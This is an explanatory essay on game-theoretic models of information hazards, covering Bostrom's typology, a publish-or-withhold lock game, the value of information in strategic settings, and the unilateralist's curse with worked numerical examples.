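# Game-theoretic models of information hazards and Roko's basilisk

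## What an information hazard is, and the game theory needed to model one

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogued about thirty types. The usual example is the genome of a lethal virus, but a medical diagnosis, a trade secret or the ending of a film can also qualify.

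Game theory is the formal study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It is useful for modeling information hazards because most of them involve at least two parties, someone who knows something and someone who would act differently on learning it. It also applies to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future superintelligence might punish those who knew it could exist and did not help create it.

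### The definition and its limits

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but he leaves such cases out because how they cause harm is obvious. He also leaves out speech that causes harm because it is an order, such as a dictator's command to invade.

An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever results. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which creates an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Replying to a reader, the guide's author adds that the risk is of some harm, not necessarily net harm, which Bostrom does not say explicitly. A finding can therefore be an information hazard and still be worth publishing. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry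 on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its risks.

Whether information is a hazard can also depend on whose point of view one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is a hazard for the criminal but probably good for everyone else.

### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards by how the information travels and, separately, by what it does when it arrives. He distinguishes six modes of transfer:

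- Data: specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence.
- Idea: a general notion without the details. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a capable developer needs.
- Attention: pointing at something already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search among them, so a public debate about defending against viral attacks tells him where to look.
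- Template: an example to copy, such as a firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor can imitate.
- Signaling: what an act tells others about the person who does it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like one.
- Evocation: the manner of telling. A vivid description can set off a state of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

Sorted by effect, information hazards fall into six broad groups, from adversarial risks to the risks of technological development. Four of the types within these groups matter most for strategic models. An enemy hazard is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information, as when spies copy the blueprints of a new weapon. A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something weakens one's ability to commit to a course of action. For example, a blindfolded driver racing head-on at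 a rival has an advantage because he can't see when to swerve, and he would lose it if he could see.

A knowing-too-much hazard makes someone a target because of what they know. When Stalin's wife killed herself in 1932, officials said she had died of appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced both to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. An unveiling hazard threatens arrangements that people support because they do not know their own future. Wealthy voters might stop backing a social safety net if they were certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it.

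### Who comes to harm

People often confuse three different situations. The examples in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey that uses Bostrom's definition, include one of each.

Some information, such as instructions for covering up a crime, helps a person harm others. Other information harms whoever learns it, as a diagnosis can distress a patient. This second group includes blackmail, because it cannot begin until the target hears of it, and would include Roko's basilisk if the argument worked. Information can also harm its holder when it gets out, as a leaked trade secret damages a business.

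These cases differ in how the information causes harm, and one fact can cause harm in several ways. A diagnosis distresses the patient who hears it, and the patient may also lose a job if an employer learns of it. Convergence Analysis notes that there is no settled name for information that directly harms the person who knows it ("knowledge hazard" is one proposal), and that some people wrongly use "information hazard" for that case alone. This confusion matters in practice because advice to stop reading might protect someone from a fact that harms its readers, but it does not protect people from a weapon built from a published design.

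### A publish-or-withhold game

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely sold electronic lock. She can publish it or withhold it. An outsider with the skill to open locks sees what she does and then acts. If she publishes it, he can exploit the flaw for burglary or take paid work repairing locks. If she withholds it, he can search for the flaw himself or do nothing.

These two are the players. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define as a number that reflects how desirable the outcome is to that player, for whatever reason. Payoffs can reflect concern for other people, so the researcher here counts the lock owners' losses as her own. The numbers are invented for illustration.

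| Researcher | Outsider | Researcher's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Exploits the flaw | −4 | 3 |
| Publishes | Repairs locks | 2 | 2 |
| Withholds | Searches for the flaw | −7 | −1 |
| Withholds | Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |

The researcher gains 2 in professional credit from publishing. If a burglary follows, the owners lose 6, which brings her payoff down to −4. If the outsider finds the flaw himself, the owners lose 7 because nobody has warned them. Burglary is worth 3 to him and repair work is worth 2, while searching for the flaw lowers his payoff by 4.

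A strategy is a complete plan, so the outsider's strategy has to cover both what he does if the researcher publishes and what he does if she withholds, although only one of these will happen. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, this game has two equilibria. In the first, the researcher withholds, and the outsider plans to exploit a published flaw but leave an unpublished one alone. In the second, the outsider plans to search if she withholds, so she publishes, because she prefers −4 to −7. He gets 3 and never has to search.

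The second equilibrium depends on the outsider's threat to search if the researcher withholds. The threat is not credible, meaning that she has no reason to believe he would carry it out. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, removes this equilibrium. If she publishes, he exploits, since 3 beats 2. If she withholds, he leaves the lock alone, since 0 beats −1. Anticipating this, she chooses between −4 and 0, so she withholds.

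Both players would rather have the outcome in which she publishes and he repairs locks, which gives them 2 each. He can promise to behave, but once the flaw is public he gains more by breaking the promise. He needs a commitment, which is a binding choice, made in advance and visible to others, to act in a certain way later even if it is then against his interests. Suppose he lodges a deposit of 2 that he forfeits if he turns to burglary. Exploiting the flaw now brings him 1 and repairing locks brings 2, so she can safely publish and both end up with 2. Turocy and von Stengel give a similar example, in which a service provider who fixes the quality of the service before the customer decides raises both payoffs from 1 to 2.

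Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, gives two conditions for this to work. The other player must be able to observe the commitment, since otherwise anyone could claim to have made one, and it must be irreversible, since otherwise the game is unchanged. A commitment can also be harmful. If the outsider could visibly bind himself to search whenever she withheld, his empty threat would become credible, so she would publish and he would get a payoff of 3.

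This game has one outsider and nobody else who might find the flaw and fix it, so it shouldn't be read as a case for secrecy. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) directly models whether secrecy helps, and concludes that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny.

### What the players know about each other

To reason as she did, the researcher had to know the outsider's payoffs and know that he would act on them. In longer games, players need to know more about each other's knowledge. The first player, for example, has to know what the second knows about the third move. Game theorists usually avoid tracking these layers by assuming that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

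Common knowledge is stronger than everyone knowing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that at least one person was messy. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second, because each reasons that the other would have wiped his face at the first ring if he had seen only clean faces.

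Announcing a fact that everybody already knows can change what people do, so "it was already public" is an incomplete defence of publication. Bostrom makes the separate point that publication can draw attention to the information.

Ordinary people may never have common knowledge in this strict sense. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) argues that only ideally rational people share it, and that theories about such people do not yield predictions about the rest of us. On that view, equilibria that require common knowledge show what ideal reasoners would do, and we need separate evidence that anyone behaves that way.

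A milder kind of ignorance is easier to model. Suppose the researcher does not know whether the outsider is the burglar from the table or an honest locksmith who would only repair locks, though the outsider himself knows. If she thinks he is a burglar with probability q, her expected payoff from publishing is 2(1 − q) − 4q, or 2 − 6q. Her payoff from withholding is 0, because neither type gains enough from searching to try it. She therefore publishes if q is below one third. For example, she expects 0.8 from publishing when q is one fifth and −1 when q is one half.

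The result is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which players hold private information and act on beliefs updated by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). So far she has seen no evidence that would change her estimate. But a published finding has many readers, so her q is the chance that at least one of them is a burglar who acts on it. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of being such a burglar, q exceeds one third with 41 readers.

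### Who decides, and what silence tells the others

The lock owners have no move in this game. Their losses affect the researcher's payoff only because she cares about them. If she cared only about professional credit, she would publish every time, for a payoff of 2, and the owners would bear the losses from any burglaries.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer finds the flaw and that a recall would cost it 5. It withholds the information even if every reader is an honest locksmith. To an outsider, its silence looks the same as the researcher's, although she was protecting the owners and the manufacturer is protecting its profits. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) presents a game about whistleblowing in which the danger falls on the person who speaks. Alice may try to leak information, and Tom may try to censor the broadcast or unmask her. Alice compares her expected payoff from leaking, including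 the possibility of prison, with the 0 she gets by staying quiet. The game is again solved by working backward from the last move.

Anyone who builds such a model therefore has to state who makes the decision, who bears the harm, and who knows what. Real institutions face the same problem. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lets researchers withhold dangerous material, but warns that without a procedure this exception could become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes a committee that includes an independent reviewer and signs a public log of what it has withheld and when it will reconsider each decision.

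Such a log can do harm, which the lock game can measure. Suppose the outsider is again a burglar, but he does not know whether the researcher has found anything. He thinks a flaw is 50% likely. With better tools, a search now takes 2 from his payoff, so he nets 1 if he finds a flaw and loses 2 if the lock is sound. He therefore searches only if he thinks a flaw is more than two-thirds likely.

If the researcher never comments on any lock, he learns nothing from her silence. His probability that the lock has a flaw stays at one half, a search is worth −0.5 to him, and he doesn't search. This is a Bayesian equilibrium, provided that she gains nothing by announcing that a lock is sound. If she instead announces three out of every four sound locks and keeps quiet about flaws, she is silent in five cases out of eight, and four of those five locks have a flaw. By Bayes' rule, his probability of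 a flaw after her silence rises to four fifths, a search is worth 0.4, and he searches. She kept quiet to protect the owners, but they lose 7, one more than they would have lost if she had published. A log entry recording that she has withheld a flaw would make him certain that the flaw exists.

The policy of never commenting is also fragile. If she got even a little credit for announcing that a lock is sound, she would announce every sound lock, and her silence about any other lock would then reveal that it is flawed.

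A policy can also reveal some information and withhold the rest. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies games in which an AI system trusted by both an attacker and a defender can inform them about the state of the world. In some of these games, a policy that reveals certain states and sends the same uninformative message in all others helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, which full disclosure cannot do. But the attacker's knowledge that such a system exists can change his incentives and leave the defender worse off than with no system.

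## How more knowledge can leave players worse off

On average, free information cannot leave a rational person worse off if nobody else reacts to what she knows. If others react, learning something can leave her worse off, and sometimes it leaves everyone worse off.

### Why a lone decision-maker cannot lose

The researcher in the lock game does not know whether the outsider is a burglar or an honest locksmith. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she withholds the flaw and gets 0. Suppose she can first look him up in a register, for free and without his knowing. She then publishes and gets 2 if he is a locksmith, and withholds and gets 0 if he is a burglar, so her expected payoff before looking is 1.

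The register can help her even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right four times out of five. If the entry is "locksmith", there is still a one-fifth chance that he is a burglar, and publishing is worth 0.8. If the entry is "burglar", she withholds and gets 0. The two entries are equally likely, so she expects 0.4. A register no better than a coin toss would be worth nothing to her, but no register could lower her expected payoff, because she can always ignore it.

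The general argument has the same form. Let P(s) be the probability of receiving a signal s, and let U(a, s) be the expected utility of an act a once she has received it. Without the signal she has to pick one act for all cases. With it, she can pick the best act for each case:

max over a of Σ P(s) U(a, s) ≤ Σ P(s) [max over a of U(a, s)]

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because after each signal her best act is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. David Blackwell had earlier shown that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when one could reproduce the poorer source by adding random noise to the better one.

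The result holds on average, not in every case. One in five people listed as locksmiths on the imperfect register is a burglar, and the researcher loses 4 by looking one of them up. The result also assumes that information affects her only through her choices, so it does not cover a patient who is distressed by a diagnosis.

The step about ignoring the signal can fail because it assumes that each act has the same payoff whether or not she has looked. If other people see her look and change their plans, ignoring what she learned no longer gets her the old result. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference between competitive and noncompetitive settings, because competitors are part of the environment and may change their behavior when someone investigates another part of it.

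### A card game in which seeing the card hurts

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies how far an outsider with relevant information can steer a game by choosing what to tell the players. A card game associated with their work shows how a player can end up worse off by learning the answer.

Ann and Ben guess the color of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Ann calls a color aloud, and then Ben does. If they call the same color, each gets 2, whether or not they are right. If they call different colors, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets 0.

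When neither knows the color, Ben does best by contradicting Ann. That gives him a 50% chance of 6, for an expected payoff of 3, while agreeing with her gives him only 2. Ann also has a 50% chance of 6, so her expected payoff is 3 too.

Now suppose Ann sees the card first, and Ben knows that she has seen it. If she calls the true color, Ben gets 2 by copying her and 0 by contradicting her, so he copies and each gets 2. Bluffing doesn't help Ann, because she gets 2 whatever she calls as long as Ben copies her. If there were any chance that he would contradict her, she would gain by calling the true color, and then he would do better to copy. Each player therefore gets 2 in every equilibrium, which is 1 less than if Ann had not seen the card.

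Ann can't solve this by promising to ignore what she saw. If Ben believed her and contradicted her, she could call the true color and collect 6. Ben has to see her refuse to look, and she would pay up to 1 to be able to do that. Visible ignorance can protect people from threats for a similar reason.

Ann's loss depends on Ben knowing that she has seen the card. If she peeked without his suspecting it, he would still contradict her, and she would get 6 while he got 0. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual analysis mistakenly compares the equilibria of two different games. He places both situations inside one larger game of incomplete information and shows that a player cannot be worse off if only that player becomes better informed. On this view, Ann loses in the original example because Ben has learned something too, namely that she knows the color.

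There is no general rule about which kinds of information each side will prefer. Borm (1988) studied two-person conflicts in which one player learns something about a chance event, and found that both players can rank the kinds of information in any way the definitions allow.

### A forecast that ruins insurance

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it at once. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a community of risk-averse people might pay an expert to keep quiet.

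Suppose one farmer harvests 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and the reverse is true for another. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his wealth, so he dislikes risk. On his own, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests and split them equally, each is certain to have 50, which gives him a utility of 7.07.

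Now suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before they can sign a contract. The farmer who is about to harvest 100 has nothing to gain from pooling, so he refuses. Beforehand, each farmer has an even chance of being the one who harvests 100, so the coming forecast lowers his expected utility from 7.07 to 5. A guaranteed 25 would also give him a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as much as 25 of his pooled 50 to prevent the forecast.

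Bostrom says that insurance moves wealth from the fortunate to the unfortunate as well as reducing uncertainty. The forecast removes the farmers' uncertainty, but they lose the transfer, so one of them is left with nothing. Each had wanted the transfer for selfish reasons before he knew which of them would be lucky. If insurance only reduced uncertainty, Bostrom remarks, better predictions would do no harm, because they would remove the need for insurance along with the possibility of it.

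If the farmers sign a binding contract before the forecast arrives, each still gets 50. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic than the reverse, because people trade and gather information continuously.

The effect of a forecast also depends on whether anyone can use it to produce more. Suppose each farmer, knowing the weather, can plant a more suitable crop and harvest y more. Without pooling, his expected utility is ½√(100 + y) + ½√y, which equals 7.07 when y is 12.5. If the forecast adds more than 12.5 to each harvest, both farmers are better off with it, even though it ends their insurance. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) likewise find that public information has positive value in some kinds of industry and negative value in others.

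People may spend real resources to learn something that benefits them privately but is worth nothing to the group. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone holds claims to 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in another. A trader who secretly learns which state is coming can sell his worthless claims on the other state at the old prices, which raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust, nobody's consumption changes, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

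The farmers also agree about the odds, which helps explain why both want the information withheld. People who disagree about the odds may want it revealed. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces information worth $5 to society. Several owners, each convinced that his own horse is the fastest, may still share the cost because each expects to win his bets.

### When information cannot hurt

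*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which more information benefits everyone. The condition is that, among all the combinations of payoffs the players could reach with the better information, one is best for every player. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives any player more. A lone decision-maker always meets this condition, because only one person's payoff has to be maximized.

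The card game also meets this condition if its payoffs are changed so that Ann and Ben each get 6 when both call the right color and 0 otherwise. When neither has seen the card, Ben copies Ann and each gets 3 on average. If Ann sees the card, she can call the right color and Ben can copy her, so each gets 6, the highest possible payoff.

The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. Scarsini and colleagues show that for any range of possible payoffs with no single best combination for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player does better when the players know less. In other games with those payoffs, more information may harm no one.

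Information can harm rational people even when their interests do not conflict, if a conflict requires an opponent or someone who expects to benefit from the disclosure. Before the forecast, both farmers want to pool their harvests, and both want the forecaster to stay silent. Neither is trying to exploit the other, and neither gains on average from the forecast.

But each farmer cares only about his own wealth, so they would disagree about how to divide any harvest. If each valued the other's utility as much as his own, the lucky farmer would hand over half his harvest after the forecast, and the forecast would do no harm. The claim is much more plausible if "conflicting interests" just means that people rank the final outcomes differently. Even then, such conflict isn't enough to cause harm, since a contract signed before the forecast would protect both farmers.

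People with identical interests can still end up worse off if they fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers have lost contact and want to meet at a bridge. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. They know that the north bridge is open and think the south bridge may be closed, so both go north. If both then hear on the radio that the south bridge is open, they have two equally good meeting places. If each picks one at random, they meet only half the time. Both going north is still an equilibrium and still gives them the best outcome, but they no longer have a reason to expect each other there. The claim therefore also depends on people with the same goals finding the best equilibrium.

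### A known last round

Ignorance can also sustain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average.

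If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round, each expects a total payoff of 30. A player who defects at the start gets 5 in that round and an expected 9 from the rest, for a total of 14. Neither has a reason to defect, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose someone announces the number of rounds in advance. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. In the round before that, they know they will defect in the last round whatever happens, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player now gets 1 per round, or 10 on average, instead of 30. Bostrom treats this case as an unveiling hazard, the same type as the loss of insurance.

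In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, not knowing when the game will end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since constant defection is an equilibrium either way. Backward induction from a known last round also depends on common knowledge that both players will follow it.

### Failures that nobody can reverse

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) argues that permanent failure can make information harmful even without a coordination problem. In the model, players can't observe the true condition of something that could collapse for good, such as a bank or a government. They share a public signal about it, choose together in advance how precise that signal will be, and can't gather more information privately. If their shared belief becomes pessimistic enough, someone acts in a way that may cause collapse. Kirk measures results by the chance of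 survival and concludes that precise information lowers it, so the players need to keep the signal somewhat vague.

A bank run shows how information can help or hurt, depending on what people believed beforehand. Suppose that depositors keep their money in a bank as long as they think it is at least 60% likely to be sound, and that any run destroys the bank. If they think it is 70% likely to be sound and learn nothing more, the bank survives. An audit that reveals the truth would lower its chance of surviving to 70%, because depositors would run if they learned it was unsound. But if they start at 50%, they run unless they learn more, so an audit would raise the bank's chance of surviving from zero to 50%.

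Kirk claims more than this, but his proofs do not support it. His argument requires the chance of survival to be a concave function of belief near the point where people change their behavior, so that spreading beliefs out lowers the average chance. But his proof describes a slope that rises at that point, which would make the function convex there, and spreading beliefs out would then raise the average. He also constructs a two-player game in which, he claims, every equilibrium risks collapse when signals are precise. In that game, a single withdrawal causes collapse and gives a payoff of zero, while continuing never gives a negative payoff. Both players can therefore continue forever in equilibrium, however precise the signals are.

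Another of Kirk's examples has a single decision-maker, a colonial power deciding how much to extract from a colony that might revolt. If it maximizes expected revenue, clearer information cannot reduce that expected revenue, because it can ignore what it learns. Clearer information could still reduce the chance of keeping the colony if it led the colonial power to extract more. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) notes that the standard results rely on expected utility across all outcomes, whereas Kirk's result is about survival. Irreversible failure alone therefore doesn't overturn the standard result that more information cannot lower a lone decision-maker's expected utility.

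### An adviser who cannot promise silence

The disclosure examples in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* use simpler assumptions and can be checked by hand. The AI system that both players trust acts as an adviser. Its goal is to help the defender, and the attacker knows this. The adviser chooses its message after seeing the state of the world and cannot commit in advance to saying nothing.

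Public advice may be useless. Suppose the defender and the attacker each search one of two places that are equally likely to hold a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it equally, even if both pick the wrong place. Without advice, each expects half. A private tip to the defender would raise the defender's expected share to three quarters. A public tip sends both players to the right place, so each still gets half.

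Private advice can make the defender worse off. In one game, she can guess which of two equally likely states is true or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. A wrong guess gives her −10, so without advice she declines. The attacker's best reply is R, which gives her 3. If he knows that an adviser will tell her the true state, he expects her to guess correctly and switches to L, which gives her 2. Ignoring the advice wouldn't restore her payoff of 3, because declining to guess against L would give her only 1.

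Public advice can do much more damage. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The adviser can choose to prove to the attacker which is true. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

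Without an adviser, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So he chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

An adviser, if present, will always reveal that a strong defender is strong, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. The attacker therefore infers from the adviser's silence that a defender is weak, just as someone could infer a flaw in a lock from the researcher's silence. He responds with a major attack, which gives her −10. Revealing her weakness would lead to the same attack, so the adviser cannot help a weak defender.

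The defender's expected payoff is therefore the average of 3 and −10, or −3.5, compared with 2 without the adviser. The attacker's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the adviser could commit in advance to staying silent in both cases, the attacker would learn nothing from the silence and return to the minor attack, and the defender would get 2 again. A competitor in a race who can prove how far ahead it is may face similar pressure to disclose its lead.

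## Well-meaning people who can each publish a dangerous finding

In the lock game, only one researcher could publish the flaw. Suppose instead that five researchers find it independently and care only about the lock owners. If even one publishes, the flaw is public. The outcome therefore depends on whoever thinks most highly of publishing, and that person is more likely than the other four to have overestimated its benefits.

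When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action on their own judgment, the group tends to take it too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their opening example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

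Nobody in this example is selfish, and publishing has the same value whoever does it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same name to a different problem, in which rivals race to build artificial general intelligence and each cares who builds it because it trusts its own safeguards more than the other's.

### How the risk grows with the group

Let V be the total benefit of publishing a finding minus the total harm, counting everyone affected. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error that averages zero, so nobody is biased toward publishing. Each person publishes if their estimate is above zero.

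Suppose V is negative. A person wrongly publishes only if their error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one person stays quiet with probability F(−V), and all N stay quiet with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them publishes is therefore:

1 − F(−V)^N

For example, let V be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.841, which gives these results:

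| People who can publish | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A larger group has better information in total, but its members don't pool it. If the five people averaged their estimates and published only if the average was positive, they would publish this finding 1.3% of the time. When they act separately, the highest estimate alone determines whether the finding is published, and the highest of five errors is 1.16 on average. Bostrom and his coauthors compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

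A harmful finding is most likely to be published when the harm is slight. With five people and the same errors, someone publishes a finding worth −0.1 about 95% of the time, but a finding worth −3 less than 1% of the time. So the curse matters for catastrophic findings only if people's estimates of them are also very uncertain. If a finding is useful, having more potential publishers helps. One person withholds a finding worth 1 16% of the time, but five people almost never all withhold it.

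### Two cases from nuclear physics

Bostrom and colleagues give two historical examples about nuclear weapons. In one, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. In 1979, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought the benefits were greater.

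The physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He first vowed to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which on this account started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb program, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

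Neither case fits the model exactly. The four governments had military reasons for secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought was best for the world. Rotblat spoke up because the war had changed the situation, although the errors he later regretted are of the kind in the model. Bostrom and his coauthors say it may be too early to judge whether either decision was a mistake. Their example of a clear failure does not involve information. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, where many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

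### Three ways to hold back

To remedy this, Bostrom and his coauthors propose the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good who knows that others could act too should become less willing to act alone. They should hold back just enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often.

One way to do this is to share evidence and discuss it until people agree. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and they may not know who else has made the discovery. Discussion is especially awkward for an information hazard, since explaining the finding to others may be the disclosure in dispute.

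People who can't talk to each other can still adjust their own estimates. Suppose that, before anyone studies a finding, its value follows a standard normal distribution, as do the errors in people's estimates of it. One person acting alone should publish if their estimate is above 0. If two people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

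The threshold is 0.54 because a person with exactly that estimate has no reason to prefer publishing to withholding. Half of the variation in estimates is noise, so that estimate alone suggests a true value of about 0.27. But publishing makes a difference only if the other person stays quiet, which means that the other person's estimate is below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value from 0.27 to 0.

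This caution blocks few beneficial findings. If four people use a threshold of 1 instead of 0, the chance that someone publishes a finding worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance for a finding worth 1 falls only from 99.9% to 94%. However, each person has to know roughly how many others could publish and expect them to be equally cautious. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation in practice, where values rarely come as single numbers.

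Under the remaining approach, people keep their own opinions but defer when they act. Bostrom and his coauthors summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, a group of any size publishes a finding worth −1 just 16% of the time. A majority vote among five people reduces the rate to 3%.

Existing institutions can also keep one scientist from deciding for everyone. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous material and seek outside advice. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. But national rules don't solve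 the problem if many countries can act, because the most permissive country can decide for everyone.

If people cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and publish only if they think a majority would approve. This requires no disclosure, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. An imagined vote also leaves open who should count as a voter. Scientists who avoided a line of research because they thought it dangerous may be unable to publish anything about it, and leaving them out biases the vote toward publication. People affected by publication may also have a claim to vote. But it seems unfair to give a vote to someone who intends to publish whatever the result.

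### What a rational person would infer from silence

The 58% figure assumes that each person acts on their own estimate without considering what the others' silence means. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational people with the same goal would take that silence into account. It applies a result from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal when jurors vote strategically. Similarly, a group in which anyone can publish needs unanimity to keep a secret.

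Suppose a paper is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a useful one. Each person then wants to publish if they think the paper is more than 50% likely to be useful. Each privately forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which is right 75% of the time. They can't communicate, and they decide at the same time.

Suppose five people each plan to publish a paper if their own impression of it is favourable, and Carla's is. If anyone else publishes, her choice makes no difference, so she should consider only the case in which nobody else does, which means the other four have unfavourable impressions. With one favourable impression and four unfavourable ones, the chance that the paper is useful is only 1 in 28, so Carla should withhold it. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to follow their own impression.

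Everyone always staying quiet isn't an equilibrium either. If the other four stayed quiet whatever they thought, Carla would learn nothing from their silence. Based on her own impression alone, the paper would be 75% likely to be useful, so she should publish it.

The equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy lies between these two plans. People with unfavourable impressions stay quiet, and people with favourable ones publish with probability r. For this to be an equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression must expect to do equally well by publishing or staying quiet, since otherwise they would always choose the better option.

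With 15 people, r can be worked out from the odds that the paper is useful. A favourable impression makes those odds 3 to 1. If the paper is useful, each of the other 14 people stays quiet with probability 1 − 0.75r. If it is harmful, each stays quiet with probability 1 − 0.25r. The odds after 14 silences have to be even:

3 × [(1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r)]^14 = 1

This gives an r of about 0.145, so each person with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. The table compares this with other ways the same 15 people could decide.

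| How the group decides | Harmful paper appears | Useful paper stays hidden | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never | 49% |
| Equilibrium without communication | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One chosen person decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In larger groups, each person is less likely to publish, but more people could. The two effects balance, so the errors do not disappear. As N grows, r multiplied by N approaches about 2.2. If the paper is harmful, a quarter of the group have favourable impressions, so the expected number of people who publish is about 0.55. The chance that nobody publishes is e^(−0.55), or 58%, so the harmful paper appears 42% of the time. If the paper is useful, the expected number is about 1.65, and the chance that nobody publishes is e^(−1.65), or 19%.

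These figures depend on how bad the two mistakes are. If publishing a harmful paper is twice as bad as withholding a useful one, a very large group publishes a harmful paper only 18% of the time but withholds a useful one 54% of the time.

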